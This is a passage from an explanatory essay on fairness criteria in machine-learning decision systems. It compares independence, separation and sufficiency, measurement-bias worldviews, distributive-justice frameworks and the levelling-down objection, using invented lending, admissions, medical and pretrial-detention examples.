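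Neither worldview supports sufficiency. When sufficiency holds for a yes-or-no decision, the recorded base-rate gap equals the selection gap times the difference in repayment rates between approved and refused applicants. The selection gap is therefore at least as large as the base-rate gap, and Yeom and Tschantz prove that the selection gap can come arbitrarily close to 100 percentage points.

The three lending rules show the consequences. The true repayment gap between A and B is 30 points under WYSIWYG and zero under WAE.

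| | Rate equalized | Selection gap | Amplifies under WYSIWYG? | Amplifies under WAE? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | Error rates | 18 points | No | Yes |
| Rule 2 | Selection rate | 0 points | No | No |
| Rule 3 | Precision | 35 points | Yes | Yes |

Requiring independence reduces accuracy if WAE is false, even though Rule 2 passes in both columns. Yeom and Tschantz prove that a model with equal selection rates has an accuracy, averaged over the two groups, of at most 1 − ½ × (true gap). With a true gap of 30 points, the limit is 85%. The bank could reach it by judging everyone in A correctly and approving 60 people in B, half of whom would not repay. Requiring independence can also create legal risk. In Ricci v. DeStefano, the US Supreme Court held that an employer had discriminated unlawfully by throwing out the results of a job-related test because of a racial gap.

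A rule can satisfy separation and still be unfair when the records are biased. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, discuss the possibility that lenders are more lenient with men who pay late than with women who do, so that equally reliable borrowers end up with different credit histories. If such leniency explained the whole repayment gap between A and B, rule 1 would still have equal error rates on the records, but its 18-point gap in approvals would not reflect any difference in reliability.

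By the same test, COMPAS's higher-risk label amplifies the disparity between Black and white defendants even if arrests reflect reoffending perfectly. In ProPublica's published counts, the two groups' recorded reoffending rates differ by 12 percentage points, while the shares rated higher risk differ by 24. If police also arrest Black people more readily for the same crime, as Yeom and Tschantz think likely, the true gap in reoffending is smaller and the amplification greater.

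A defender of COMPAS could answer that a cut-off can widen a gap even when the score is calibrated. For example, the earlier predictor that gave everyone their group's repayment rate turned a 30-point gap into a 100-point one. Someone who accepts sufficiency therefore has reason to doubt that amplification is the right test. Yeom and Tschantz present amplification as one warning sign among several, and they leave open whether some other test would support sufficiency. The amplification test can also miss a model that is always right about one group and always wrong about the other, as can a comparison of selection rates alone.

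### College admissions: ability now or potential at birth

Before a college can choose between the axioms, it has to decide which quality it wants to select for and at what point in an applicant's life. Suppose 100 applicants come from well-funded schools and 100 from poorly funded ones, with these (invented) figures:

| | Well-funded schools | Poorly funded schools | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the potential at birth to succeed in college | 60 | 60 | 0 |
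| Able to succeed at the time of application | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Pass the entrance test | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The schools, or other circumstances, produced the first 10 points of the gap, and the test added another 10. If the college admits 45 applicants from the first group and 35 from the second, its decisions have a gap of 10 points. With the same applicants, test and decisions, none of this gap is amplification if the construct is ability at the time of application, but all of it is if the construct is potential at birth.

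Friedler and colleagues describe three philosophies that a college might adopt. First, it might want students who have already reached a high level. It would then adopt WYSIWYG if it trusted the test, or WAE if it attributed group differences to flaws in the test, such as culturally loaded questions. They cite research that verbal questions on the SAT, a US admissions test, work differently for African-American students. Second, the college might look for innate potential, regardless of how an applicant's life has affected it. Third, it might see admissions as a social equalizer and treat applicants as if their class backgrounds had been the same, which makes WAE a policy rather than a belief about the applicants.

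The college's choice of philosophy depends on how far it thinks applicants should bear the consequences of their upbringing. That is a moral question, so more data about the applicants would not settle it.

Friedler and colleagues treat "the groups are equal" and "the groups should be treated as equal" as a single axiom, because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck and colleagues object that this hides the moral question. They add a fourth space, for innate potential, and distinguish "life's bias", which acts between potential and ability, from "measurement bias", which acts between ability and score. The distinction also matters in practice, because a better test would remove the second 10-point gap in the example but not the first, and students admitted for their potential might need extra teaching. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) makes a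 related point by deriving independence from the moral assumption that everyone's effort entitles them to the same benefit.

The right construct also depends on what a prediction is for. Dunkelau and Duong (2022), in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, consider systems that predict which university students will struggle, so that staff can offer help. They accept that grading is biased, yet they favour WYSIWYG and separation. Biased marks still count towards a student's final average, so a student close to failing because of unfair marking really is at risk and needs help. Equal rates of intervention could leave some of these students without help. The argument is convincing for offers of help, but it would not apply if a university used the same predictions to reject applicants, because students whom teachers had marked down unfairly would then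 also be more likely to be rejected. Dunkelau and Duong also concede that such a system can narrow the gap between groups but cannot correct the grading.

### An unobservable construct and the cases in between

An auditor usually cannot test for amplification directly because nobody can observe the construct. Yeom and Tschantz accept this, and value the concept because it explains why people who share the same aim can still disagree about criteria. That is a fair reply, but an institution could still adopt whichever worldview suits the model it already has. Indirect evidence provides some check. For example, researchers can compare different groups' arrest rates for the same offence, or study how particular test questions work in each group. Such studies can show that a measurement is biased, but it is much harder to show how large the bias is, or that the groups would be equal without it.

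A second problem is that most real cases probably lie between the two axioms. Yeom and Tschantz therefore propose a family of hybrid worldviews, in which

true gap = α × recorded gap

for some α between 0 and 1. WAE corresponds to α = 0, and WYSIWYG implies α = 1. A model passes the matching test if the gap in its decisions is at most α times the recorded gap. In the college example, α is 0.5 for ability at the time of application.

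Rule 1 has a selection gap of 18 points and a recorded repayment gap of 30, so it passes if α is at least 0.6. Someone who thinks biased records explain more than 40% of the repayment gap should object to the rule, and someone who thinks they explain less can accept it. The disagreement about worldviews becomes a disagreement about the value of α, which is progress, although α is hard to estimate. Yeom and Tschantz expect social research and public dialogue to settle it. Setting α too low makes the model less accurate, and setting it too high lets some amplification pass the test.

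The hybrid test also does not cover records that understate a real difference, because α cannot exceed 1. It measures only the size of the gap, so a bank could pass while approving the least reliable applicants in B.

### Worlds without discrimination

A different approach is to decide what the data ought to look like. In *What Is Fairness?*, Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022) start from Aristotle's principle that equals should be treated equally, and argue that who counts as equal for a given purpose is always a normative decision. If society decides not to hold the effects of ethnicity against a defendant, the relevant probability of reoffending is the one the defendant would have in a "fictitious, normatively desired" (FiND) world. In that world, protected attributes have no causal effect on the outcome, directly or through other features such as income.

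In the FiND world, a person stays in the same group, but group membership no longer has effects. Counterfactual fairness, another causal approach, instead imagines the same person in a different group and leaves the causes at work in society unchanged.

Since nobody has data from such a world, Bothmann and colleagues approximate it by "warping" real data. They draw a diagram of what causes what and replace each feature that the protected attribute influences with the value at the same rank in the other group. For example, a non-white defendant whose number of previous offences is at the 5th percentile among non-white people of the same age gets the number at the 5th percentile among white people of that age. They do the same for the outcome and train a model on the altered data.

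In a demonstration on the COMPAS data, this lowered the average predicted reoffending rate of non-white defendants by 9.2 percentage points and left the white average almost unchanged. Individual predictions could change far more, and for one 63-year-old non-white man, the method replaced 23 previous offences with 15 and the prediction fell from 83% to 30%. Part of such a fall comes from the new model, which gives previous offences less weight for everyone. Bothmann and colleagues offer the experiment only as an illustration, because a real application would need a more complex causal diagram and help from crime experts.

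In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) show that independence, separation and sufficiency can all hold at once in the FiND world, because base rates there are equal. They tested two warping methods on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin, in which lenders had approved 68% of white applicants and 49% of Black applicants. A model trained on the original data had gaps of 11 to 19 points in selection rates, error rates and precision. After warping, no gap was larger than 2.5 points, and the models ranked applicants almost as accurately as before.

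However, these figures compare predictions with altered outcomes rather than actual ones. The data also recorded whether lenders approved a loan, not whether the borrower repaid it. A bank that used the method would still have to deal with actual repayments, and if those differed between groups, the criteria would conflict again.

In the FiND world, as under WAE, the outcome is independent of group. Its supporters have the advantage of not having to believe that the groups are equal now, but they need a correct causal diagram, which can be as hard to verify as a construct. They must also decide which effects to remove. Leininger and colleagues removed them all, while other researchers would keep those they consider legitimate.

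### Parity without equality, and equality without parity

Hertweck and colleagues formulate a natural way to combine these ideas in a single moral rule, but argue that it fails in both directions. Under this rule, decisions should satisfy independence if and only if groups have equal innate potential and either measurement bias or unjust life's bias has introduced a difference between them. The word "unjust" is needed because some differences in upbringing may be acceptable, such as whether parents read bedtime stories to their children.

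In their first counterexample, every group starts with the same risk of a severe disorder, but discrimination forces many mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, so more of their children develop it. A treatment before birth cures the disorder but causes monthly migraines. Doctors have a test that identifies affected fetuses without error. The groups have equal potential and the cause of the difference is unjust, so the rule requires equal treatment rates. But the doctors could equalize the rates only by leaving some affected children uncured or by giving healthy children migraines, which would make some people worse off and nobody better off.

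The case also shows why the fictitious-world method shouldn't be applied mechanically. The extra cases would not exist in a world without the effects of discrimination, but the children who have them in this world need treatment. Bothmann and colleagues could reply that people must first decide what a treatment should depend on, and that here it should depend on actual illness.

One objection is that the treatment is unusual because it benefits only some people, whereas nearly everyone who applies for a loan or a college place wants one. Hertweck and colleagues answer that admission to a university that is too demanding can also harm a student. This is true, but many rejected applicants would still have preferred an offer, so the treatment example may not apply to most admissions decisions.

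In the second counterexample, a flood hits a city and its suburbs, and a program decides where to send rescue drones. One group lives mostly in the crowded city, where each drone saves more people, and the other lives mostly in the suburbs. A program that maximized lives saved might give city residents ten times the chance of rescue that suburban residents have. Hertweck and colleagues argue that the two groups should have equal chances, even if they live in different places because of innate preferences and not because of injustice.

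They admit that this example is less secure than the first, since someone who wants to save as many lives as possible will disagree, and they themselves would accept a compromise between the two aims. Even so, if suburban residents have any claim to a more equal chance, it is because everyone in the flood needs rescue equally, whereas in the first case only the affected children need the treatment. That claim doesn't depend on faulty measurement or past injustice.

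## Choosing the property from a theory of justice

In the flood, everyone needs rescue, while the treatment before birth helps the affected children and would harm the others. To say what fairness requires in such cases, one has to know what a decision does for people and who has a claim to it, even if the data are perfect. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, make these judgments part of the definition of group fairness. They draw on theories of distributive justice, which concern how a society should share out benefits and burdens. In their framework, anyone who adopts a group criterion takes a position on three moral questions:

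1. How much does each possible decision benefit or harm the person it concerns?
2. Which people have an equal claim to the benefit?
3. What pattern should its distribution between groups follow?

Someone who has already chosen between WYSIWYG and WAE still has to answer these questions and choose which groups to compare. Baumann and colleagues restrict this choice to socially important groups, such as those defined by sex or race, whose membership plausibly has at least a weak causal influence on the prediction or the outcome.

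### Benefits and claims

Utility is a number for the benefit or harm of a decision, positive for a benefit and negative for a harm. A yes-or-no decision and a yes-or-no outcome can combine in four ways, so there are four utilities. In the symbol w, the first subscript stands for the decision and the second for the outcome. These values for the lending example are invented:

| | Would repay | Would not repay |
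|---|---|---|
| Approved | w₁₁ = 10 | w₁₀ = −5 |
| Refused | w₀₁ = 0 | w₀₀ = 0 |

The −5 reflects the harm that loan approval can do to an applicant who is unable to repay and ends up in debt. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Unification, Extension, and Interpretation of Group Fairness Metrics for ML-Based Decision-Making*.

People with an equal claim form a claim group. If J is the feature on which claims depend, such as need or merit, a claim group consists of everyone with the same value j. Its expected utility within group a is

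E(U ∣ J = j, group a) = w₁₁P₁₁ + w₁₀P₁₀ + w₀₁P₀₁ + w₀₀P₀₀

where P₁₁ is the share of these people who get a loan and would repay it, P₁₀ the share who get a loan and would not repay it, and so on. If all applicants have an equal claim, group A's average is (48 × 10 − 8 × 5) / 100 = 4.4. The table compares this with group B under the three lending rules.

| | Group A | Group B, rule 1 | Group B, rule 2 | Group B, rule 3 |
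|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 56% | 38% | 56% | 21% |
| Average utility, all applicants | 4.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.65 |
| Average utility, those who would repay | 8 | 8 | 10 | 6 |

Rule 2 gives B the same selection rate as A, but B gains nothing on average compared with rule 1. Of the 18 extra people rule 2 approves, 6 repay and gain a total of 60, while 12 default and lose a total of 60. Rule 3 approves far fewer people than rule 1 or rule 2 and leaves B almost as well off.

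The choice of claim group matters just as much. Under rule 1, A does far better than B if everyone has an equal claim, but A and B do equally well if only repayers have one.

### Equality of what?

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, gave this kind of problem its usual name in "Equality of what?", a lecture published in 1980. People who all favour equality can still disagree about whether to equalize money, opportunities or results. Sen's work also explains that equalizing money isn't enough, because the same resources don't give everyone the same capabilities, meaning options to be and do things. A wheelchair user, for example, may need more money than other people to travel as freely. Baumann and colleagues take this as a reason to let the four utilities differ between groups.

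The philosopher G. A. Cohen took up Sen's question in 1990. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) reports that Cohen wanted equality in conditions that do not result from people's own choices. This affects who has an equal claim as well as what to equalize. Suppose one applicant would default because of reckless spending and another because of an illness. Cohen's principle gives a reason to treat them differently, but defining claim groups only by repayment would put them together.

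### The standard criteria as special cases

Baumann and colleagues prove that each standard parity criterion requires equal expected utility, for its own claim group and under its own assumptions about the four utilities.

**Independence**, or statistical parity, gives everyone an equal claim. It also assumes that a loan has the same value whether or not the borrower repays, and so does a refusal, so that w₁₁ = w₁₀ and w₀₁ = w₀₀. The formula for expected utility then reduces to

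E(U ∣ group a) = w₀₀ + (w₁₁ − w₀₀) × P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ group a)

If w₁₁ and w₀₀ are the same in both groups and differ from each other, expected utilities are equal exactly when selection rates are equal. (If w₁₁ and w₀₀ were the same number, nobody would care about the decision and every rule would pass.)

**Equal opportunity** gives a claim only to people who would repay. The two utilities for non-repayers drop out, which leaves

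E(U ∣ Y = 1, group a) = w₀₁ + (w₁₁ − w₀₁) × P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, group a)

The last factor is the true positive rate, so the criterion matches equal expected utility if w₁₁ and w₀₁ differ and neither depends on the group.

**Predictive parity**, or equal precision, gives a claim only to people whom the bank approves:

E(U ∣ Ŷ = 1, group a) = w₁₀ + (w₁₁ − w₁₀) × P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1, group a)

Here w₁₁ and w₁₀ must differ, so an approved borrower who repays must be better or worse off than one who doesn't. Again, neither w₁₁ nor w₁₀ may depend on the group.

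Separation and sufficiency each combine two comparisons of this kind. The next table lists the conditions, assuming the utilities in each row are the same in both groups.

| Criterion | People with an equal claim | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | All applicants | w₁₁ = w₁₀ ≠ w₀₁ = w₀₀ |
| Equal opportunity | Repayers | w₁₁ ≠ w₀₁ |
| Separation | Repayers; separately, non-repayers | w₁₁ ≠ w₀₁ and w₁₀ ≠ w₀₀ |
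| Predictive parity | Approved applicants | w₁₁ ≠ w₁₀ |
| Sufficiency | Approved applicants; separately, refused applicants | w₁₁ ≠ w₁₀ and w₀₁ ≠ w₀₀ |

The result also holds for near-parity. If a loan is always worth 10 and a refusal 0, rule 1's gap of 18 percentage points in selection rates produces a gap of 1.8 in utility.

These equations make it easier to see what someone who adopts a criterion has to believe. A bank that uses equal opportunity assumes that a loan is worth the same to every repayer, that it need not consider what happens to defaulters, and that equality is worth having even if both groups do worse. Baumann and colleagues think one can reasonably dispute each assumption.

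Under predictive parity, the bank's own decision determines who has a claim, so the people it refuses have none. That seems a poor account of what a lender owes its applicants, although one may still want equal precision for other reasons, such as being able to trust an approval equally in both groups.

### When a loan is worth more to one group

The equivalence fails if the same decision has a different value in each group. Suppose a repaid loan is worth 10 to people in group A but 8 to people in group B, because sellers charge group B more. Rule 1 approves 80% of repayers in each group, so it satisfies equal opportunity. But the average utility of repayers is 0.8 × 10 = 8 in A and 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 in B.

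To raise B's utility to 8, the bank would have to approve all of B's repayers while still approving only 80% of A's. The groups would then have equal utility but unequal true positive rates. The bank could also equalize utility by cutting A's true positive rate to 64%.

Equal utility seems more humane than equal rates in this example, but it is harder to defend when B's repayers benefit more from loans than A's. If they gained 12.5 from each loan, equal utility would require the bank to approve only 64% of them, compared with 80% of A's. Few people would accept being refused more often because a loan would do them more good. Utilities are also hard to measure, as Baumann and colleagues concede, and a lender allowed to set them separately for each group could choose them to justify its existing practice.

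### Equal benefit or no envy

Economists have studied fair division for almost a century, using problems such as how to cut a cake for people with different tastes. In *Designing Fairly Fair Classifiers Via Economic Fairness Notions*, Hossain, Mladenovic and Shah adapt two ideas from this work to groups.

Group equitability requires the average utility that people get from their own outcomes to be equal across groups. This is the egalitarian pattern of Baumann and colleagues with everyone in one claim group. Group envy-freeness requires instead that the members of a group would not, on average, do better with the outcomes of the other group. If uᵢ(o) is the value of outcome o to person i, then group G does not envy group H if

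E[uᵢ(oⱼ) − uᵢ(oᵢ)] ≤ 0

where i is a random member of G and j a random member of H. Everything in this formula is valued by the preferences of G. A separate test covers the envy of H for G.

Envy-freeness and equal utility do not imply each other when people want different things. In a case adapted from Hossain and colleagues, one person values only a laptop and another values only a bicycle. If both get a bicycle, neither envies the other, but their utilities are unequal. If each gets the item that only the other wants, both have zero utility and each envies the other.

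When everyone values an outcome such as a loan at 1 and refusal at 0, the two ideas require the same thing. A group's average utility is then its approval rate, and if the rates differ, the group with the lower rate envies the other. Hossain and colleagues prove that both ideas reduce to independence when the comparison covers all applicants, to equal opportunity when it covers only repayers, and to separation when it covers repayers and non-repayers separately.

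In the example where loans buy less for B, B's repayers get an average of 6.4 from their own decisions and would get the same from A's, so they have no envy, even though A's repayers get 8. Envy-freeness therefore misses a disadvantage that arises outside the bank. Equitability detects it, but only if utilities can be compared between people. Hossain and colleagues scale each person's utilities to add up to 1, so a loan would count as 1 for everyone who gets nothing from a refusal, and the difference between 10 and 8 would disappear.

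Envy-freeness for individuals would be too strict for lending, because the bank would have to give every applicant the same answer, or at least the same chance. The group version is looser, and in simulations of targeted advertising, Hossain and colleagues found that it also restricted the system much less than group equitability did. They prove that a designer who doesn't know people's utilities can guarantee equitability only by giving everyone every outcome with equal probability.

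Other researchers instead say a group has envy if it would prefer the decisions it would get if the system treated its members as belonging to the other group. Hossain and colleagues point out that a lender could exploit this definition by training separate models for men and women, and building the men's model to recognize women and refuse them. Women would then gain nothing from switching models, so they would have no envy by this definition, even if every man got a loan and no woman did.

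### The levelling-down objection

A well-known problem with equality, whichever benefit one chooses, is that it can be achieved by levelling down, which means making a better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that developers often satisfy group criteria this way.

Baumann and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. A new drug cures a cancer but causes severe side effects in some patients. Utility is measured as healthy life lost over the next year, with 0 for a patient cured without side effects, −0.4 for an untreated patient and −0.8 for a treated patient with side effects. Treatment is worthwhile only for patients with at least a 50% chance of avoiding side effects. Minority patients have a lower chance on average, because the clinical trials did not represent them well.

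Suppose, with invented numbers, that every patient has either a 75% or a 25% chance of avoiding side effects. The chance is 75% for 60 of 100 majority patients and 20 of 100 minority patients. Treatment raises the expected utility of patients with a 75% chance from −0.4 to −0.2 and lowers that of the others from −0.4 to −0.6.

| Policy | Treated, majority | Treated, minority | Average utility, majority | Average utility, minority |
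|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat those likely to benefit | 60 | 20 | −0.28 | −0.36 |
| Treat 40 in each group | 40 | 40 | −0.32 | −0.40 |
| Treat 20 in each group | 20 | 20 | −0.36 | −0.36 |

The second policy equalizes treatment rates and makes both groups worse off, leaving the minority with the same average utility as if nobody had been treated. The third policy equalizes both treatment rates and average utility, but only by withholding the drug from 40 majority patients it would probably have helped, without benefiting any minority patient.

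The objection to policies like the third has five steps.

1. A parity criterion judges a distribution only by the gap between groups.
2. An institution can close a gap by harming the better-off group and helping nobody.
3. A change that is better for nobody is not better in any respect.
4. Closing the gap in this way is therefore no improvement, although the criterion counts it as one.
5. So parity cannot be all there is to fairness.

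The third step is the controversial one. Philosophers call it the person-affecting view because it holds that outcomes are good or bad only through their effects on people.

Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the second step with a program that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. Developers can first relabel some Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk" where the program's predictions are least certain. This finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. A gap may still remain when the false alarms become too many to continue. The developers could close it by relabelling white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", but this would only leave more cancers undetected.

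This result can occur without anyone intending it. Parity requires two rates to be equal but doesn't specify how high they should be, so developers usually pick the most accurate model among those that are equal enough. Changing uncertain predictions in both groups, up in one and down in the other, tends to reduce accuracy the least. Mittelstadt and colleagues found that example code from two popular fairness libraries, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, achieved parity in this way. They also cite research on computer vision in which most fairness methods lowered the average true positive rate of every group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also identifies cases in which fairness constraints make some subgroups significantly worse off.

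But a loss for one group is not always levelling down. If a bank can fund only 94 loans, it can approve more applicants in B only by refusing some in A, and those extra applicants gain. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept such trade-offs and object only to losses that help nobody. They admit that the usual reports, which give the gap but not each group's rate, can't show how often such losses occur, and that their own tests of the two libraries don't settle the question.

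### Other patterns of distribution

One response is to keep the framework but replace equality with another pattern. Baumann and colleagues set out three alternatives.

- **Maximin** chooses the rule under which the worse-off group has the highest expected utility. John Rawls defended a principle of this kind, the difference principle, for society as a whole.
- **Priority** maximizes k × (utility of the worse-off group) + (utility of the better-off group), where k is greater than 1. Gains to both groups count, but gains to the worse-off group count for more.
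- **Sufficiency** requires every group's expected utility to reach some threshold t, and accepts any inequality above it. (This has nothing to do with the statistical criterion of the same name.)

In the drug example, maximin rules out treating 40 patients in each group, because that policy lowers the minority's average from −0.36 to −0.40. But it ranks the other two policies equally, since the minority's average is −0.36 under both. So maximin, as stated, prevents levelling down of the worse-off group but not of the better-off group. The usual remedy is to break ties by comparing outcomes for the better-off group. A threshold of −0.38 has the same weakness, because those two policies both meet it.

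Priority does better here. With k = 2, the policy of treating those likely to benefit scores −1.00, against −1.12 for treating 40 in each group and −1.08 for treating 20 in each. It scores highest for any positive k, because neither group does better under another policy. Baumann and colleagues also suggest combining equality with a separate minimum for each group, based on what the group would have had without any fairness requirement. This would directly rule out levelling down.

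Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a practical version of sufficiency called minimum rate constraints. A developer requires every group to have at least a certain selection rate, true positive rate or precision, rather than requiring equal rates. They tested this on the Adult income data, where a standard model gave favourable predictions to women much less often than to men. Enforcing parity in the usual way raised the women's rate and lowered the men's. A minimum rate could raise the women's rate to the same level without changing the men's, although a gap then remained. A higher minimum closed the gap but reduced accuracy more.

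Setting a minimum works well for finding cancers, where a higher true positive rate is clearly good for patients. It can go wrong where the favourable decision is not always a benefit. In the drug example, a minimum treatment rate of 40% would harm the minority, and in the lending example, rule 2 raises B's selection rate by 18 percentage points without making B better off on average. A minimum should therefore apply to something that helps people, which again requires estimating utilities.

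### Equality as one value among several

Egalitarians can also answer the objection without giving up equality. Most of them are pluralists, who value equality alongside other things such as welfare. A pluralist can say that treating 20 patients in each group is better in one respect, because the groups are equal, but worse overall, because 40 people lose a treatment that would probably have helped them. A pluralist who says this denies the third step of the argument and accepts the conclusion that parity isn't all there is to fairness. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi write that Cohen and the philosopher Larry Temkin defend equality as the best description of justice before any compromise with other values, even if it means levelling down.

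The pluralist reply is reasonable, but a developer cannot apply it until someone specifies how much weight to give equality. Pluralists must say, for example, whether a hospital would be right to miss one cancer to close a gap of 10 percentage points, and different pluralists will give different answers.

Some of equality's value may also come from its effects on how people live together. Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast two legal cases of levelling down. When courts ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them. The closure left Black and white residents equally without public pools, but it expressed contempt for Black residents and did nothing to end their exclusion. In Benton County, Oregon, officials stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. This measure was temporary and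 treated same-sex couples as equals, and gay and lesbian residents understood it as support.

By the same reasoning, a developer might deliberately make a model worse for the majority so that a company could not sell it until it worked for everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that this is possible but doubt that many developers currently do it, since developers rarely give a reason for levelling down or even notice that they have done it.

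### Approximate justice

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, three of the four people who developed the framework, later argued that this way of connecting fairness criteria to theories of justice is too simple, because most such theories concern individuals. An egalitarian, for example, wants equally deserving people to be equally well off, not just the averages of two groups to match. No real system achieves the ideal distribution, so some people will get less than they should. In their 2024 paper, Hertweck and colleagues propose using group criteria to test whether these failures fall unfairly on one group.

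This calls for two separate tests. Suppose all the students in a class deserve a B, but the teacher gives a C to everyone in a small minority. Most students get the right grade, so the class as a whole is close to the ideal, yet all the errors fall on one group. By contrast, a bank that approved loans by tossing a coin would treat equally deserving applicants very differently, but without favouring any group.

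The distinction creates a problem for the other patterns of justice. The 2024 paper does not mention the earlier framework, but it rejects that framework's formulas for maximin and sufficiency. Suppose people need a utility of 10 to survive. In one group, 95% have 10.1 and 5% have 0, so the average is about 9.6. In another, 95% have 9 and 5% have 40, so the average is 10.55. The formula based on averages fails the first group and passes the second, although 95% of the second group will die. Hertweck and colleagues would instead compare the share of each group that reaches the threshold, which is 95% in the first and 5% in the second.

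Maximin has a similar flaw, because the worst-off people may belong to a group that does well on average. Hertweck and colleagues therefore look at the worst-off 5% of the population and ask whether members of each group are equally likely to be among them. Alternatively, one could compare the worst-off 5% within each group.

Both of these new tests require equality between groups, so levelling down can again satisfy them. A government could equalize the shares above the survival threshold by pushing people in the first group below it. Hertweck and colleagues recognize this and suggest that one might use a minimum here too, such as requiring 90% of every group to be above the threshold. That test would allow one group to reach 90% and another 100%, and a theory about individuals doesn't settle whether the remaining gap is a sign of injustice.

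It also does not settle which groups to compare. In *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, Cangiotti and Loi (2022) prove that any procedure that makes mistakes and always gives the same answer in the same case is unfair between at least two morally arbitrary groups. For example, one group could contain all the innocent defendants a court convicts, and another all the innocent defendants it acquits. Their wrongful conviction rates would be 100% and zero. Only a random element in the verdicts could avoid this for every possible grouping, and hardly anyone wants courts to decide that way. Cangiotti and Loi conclude that group fairness needs its own account of why some groups matter. The 2023 framework's requirement of a causal link is a start, but it does little to explain why a difference between racial groups should concern us more than one between tall and short people.

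Theories like Rawls's are also difficult to apply to a single system. A bank distributes loans, which are only a small part of what makes people's lives go well or badly. The group that gains least from its decisions may be well off in other ways, so a bank that applied maximin to its own lending might favour people who are not the worst off in society. To avoid this, the bank would have to know about its applicants' lives beyond the loan and decide how far a lender should make up for what other institutions have done.

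## The dispute over selection rates, error rates and calibration

Theories of justice can explain why someone might want groups to match in a given property. Philosophers, lawyers and statisticians have also debated the more direct claim that every fair system must equalize selection rates, or error rates, or the outcomes of people with the same score. A single fair system without the property would refute such a claim, so much of the debate consists of proposing counterexamples and arguing about whether they are fair.

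### Equal selection rates

Foulds and Pan, in *Are Parity-Based Notions of AI Fairness Desirable?*, review the arguments for and against equal selection rates and support them, at least in some settings. They begin with the argument that equality is valuable in itself. If a parent has one toy and two children who behave about equally well, it seems fairer for the children to take turns than for the slightly better behaved one to keep it. Predicting who will repay a loan is a statistical task, but deciding who gets one also distributes something people want. A bank might therefore depart from even a perfect prediction to distribute loans more equally.

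Another argument concerns past injustice. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson compared American society to a race in which one runner has shackled legs. By the time the judges notice, the shackled runner has gone ten yards and the other fifty. Removing the shackles still leaves a gap of forty yards. A college that admits students purely by predicted grades treats a similar gap between applicants as a difference in merit.

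The outcome a program learns to predict may also contain prejudice. Around 1980, St George's, a British medical school, built a program to screen applicants and adjusted it until its scores correlated more than 90% with the selection panel's. The program copied the panel's bias against women and racial minorities. An auditor who counted disagreements with the panel as errors would have found few, but comparing interview rates across groups could have exposed the bias.

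Finally, some systems do harm by repeating stereotypes, even if they don't hand out anything scarce. Foulds and Pan found that a career adviser trained on social media data tended to recommend computing and management to boys, and nursing, customer service and homemaking to girls. The adviser doesn't rank applicants by merit, so requiring parity wouldn't disrupt such a ranking.

However, a program that predicted everyone's behaviour perfectly would violate the requirement of equal selection rates whenever base rates differed, and it would be odd to call it unfair for that reason alone. The criterion also permits some very bad policies. In the lending example, the bank could approve the 56 best applicants in group A and 56 people drawn at random from group B, about 39 of whom would default. A hostile bank might do this on purpose, to use the defaults later as a reason to stop lending to B.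 The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has called any paper that adopts equal selection rates as a general measure of fairness "fundamentally flawed".

Foulds and Pan reply that developers don't have to build the bad versions. In their own work, they look for the model with the smallest disparity that keeps at least 95% of the original model's accuracy. A more cautious developer could penalize only disparities larger than those already in the data.

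They also argue about what to do when nobody knows whether a disparity is unjust. Wrongly removing a just disparity hurts groups that usually have more resources, while wrongly leaving an unjust one hurts groups that have fewer. If the chance of injustice is at least 50%, they conclude, intervening does less harm on average. In symbols, let p be the probability that the disparity is unjust, H the harm of wrongly leaving it, and h the harm of wrongly removing it. Intervening is better if

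p × H > (1 − p) × h, or equivalently p > h / (h + H)

If H is twice h, p only has to exceed one third. But the people who lose places under such a policy are near the cut-off and may be among the worst off in an advantaged group. The calculation also assumes that the favourable decision is a benefit. Under rule 2 of the lending example, equal selection rates did not benefit B on average, because the extra loans did as much harm as good.

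In their guidelines, Foulds and Pan therefore advise against equal selection rates where groups are known to differ for legitimate reasons, or where a third factor explains the gap, as the choice of department did at Berkeley. Where the harm comes from mistakes rather than from not being selected, they prefer equal error rates. They make a good case for equal selection rates as a policy for some decisions, but they give up the claim that fairness always requires them.

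### Equal error rates and the margin

One advantage of requiring equal error rates is that a perfect predictor always meets the requirement. The moral idea is that people who behave the same way should, on average, be treated the same whatever their group. A defendant who is jailed but would not have reoffended is punished for a crime that would never have happened, and it seems unfair if this happens to innocent people in one racial group more often than in another.

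The main objection is a statistical one, called infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, develop it from the case of a court deciding whom to detain before trial. If r is a defendant's risk of committing a violent crime, b the benefit of preventing one and c the cost of detention, detaining the defendant does more good than harm when

r × b ≥ c, or equivalently r ≥ c / b

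If b and c are the same for everyone, the court should use one threshold for all. What happens at this threshold, or margin, shows whether the court holds everyone to the same standard. But error rates average over everyone on one side of the threshold, including people far from it.

In the following invented example, the court knows each defendant's true risk and detains anyone at 50% or more. Each group has 100 people.

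| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 10% risk | 40 | 70 |
| People with a 60% risk | 40 | 10 |
| People with a 90% risk | 20 | 20 |
| Would reoffend (base rate) | 46% | 31% |
| Detained | 60% | 30% |
| Detained, among those who would not reoffend (false positive rate) | 33% | 9% |
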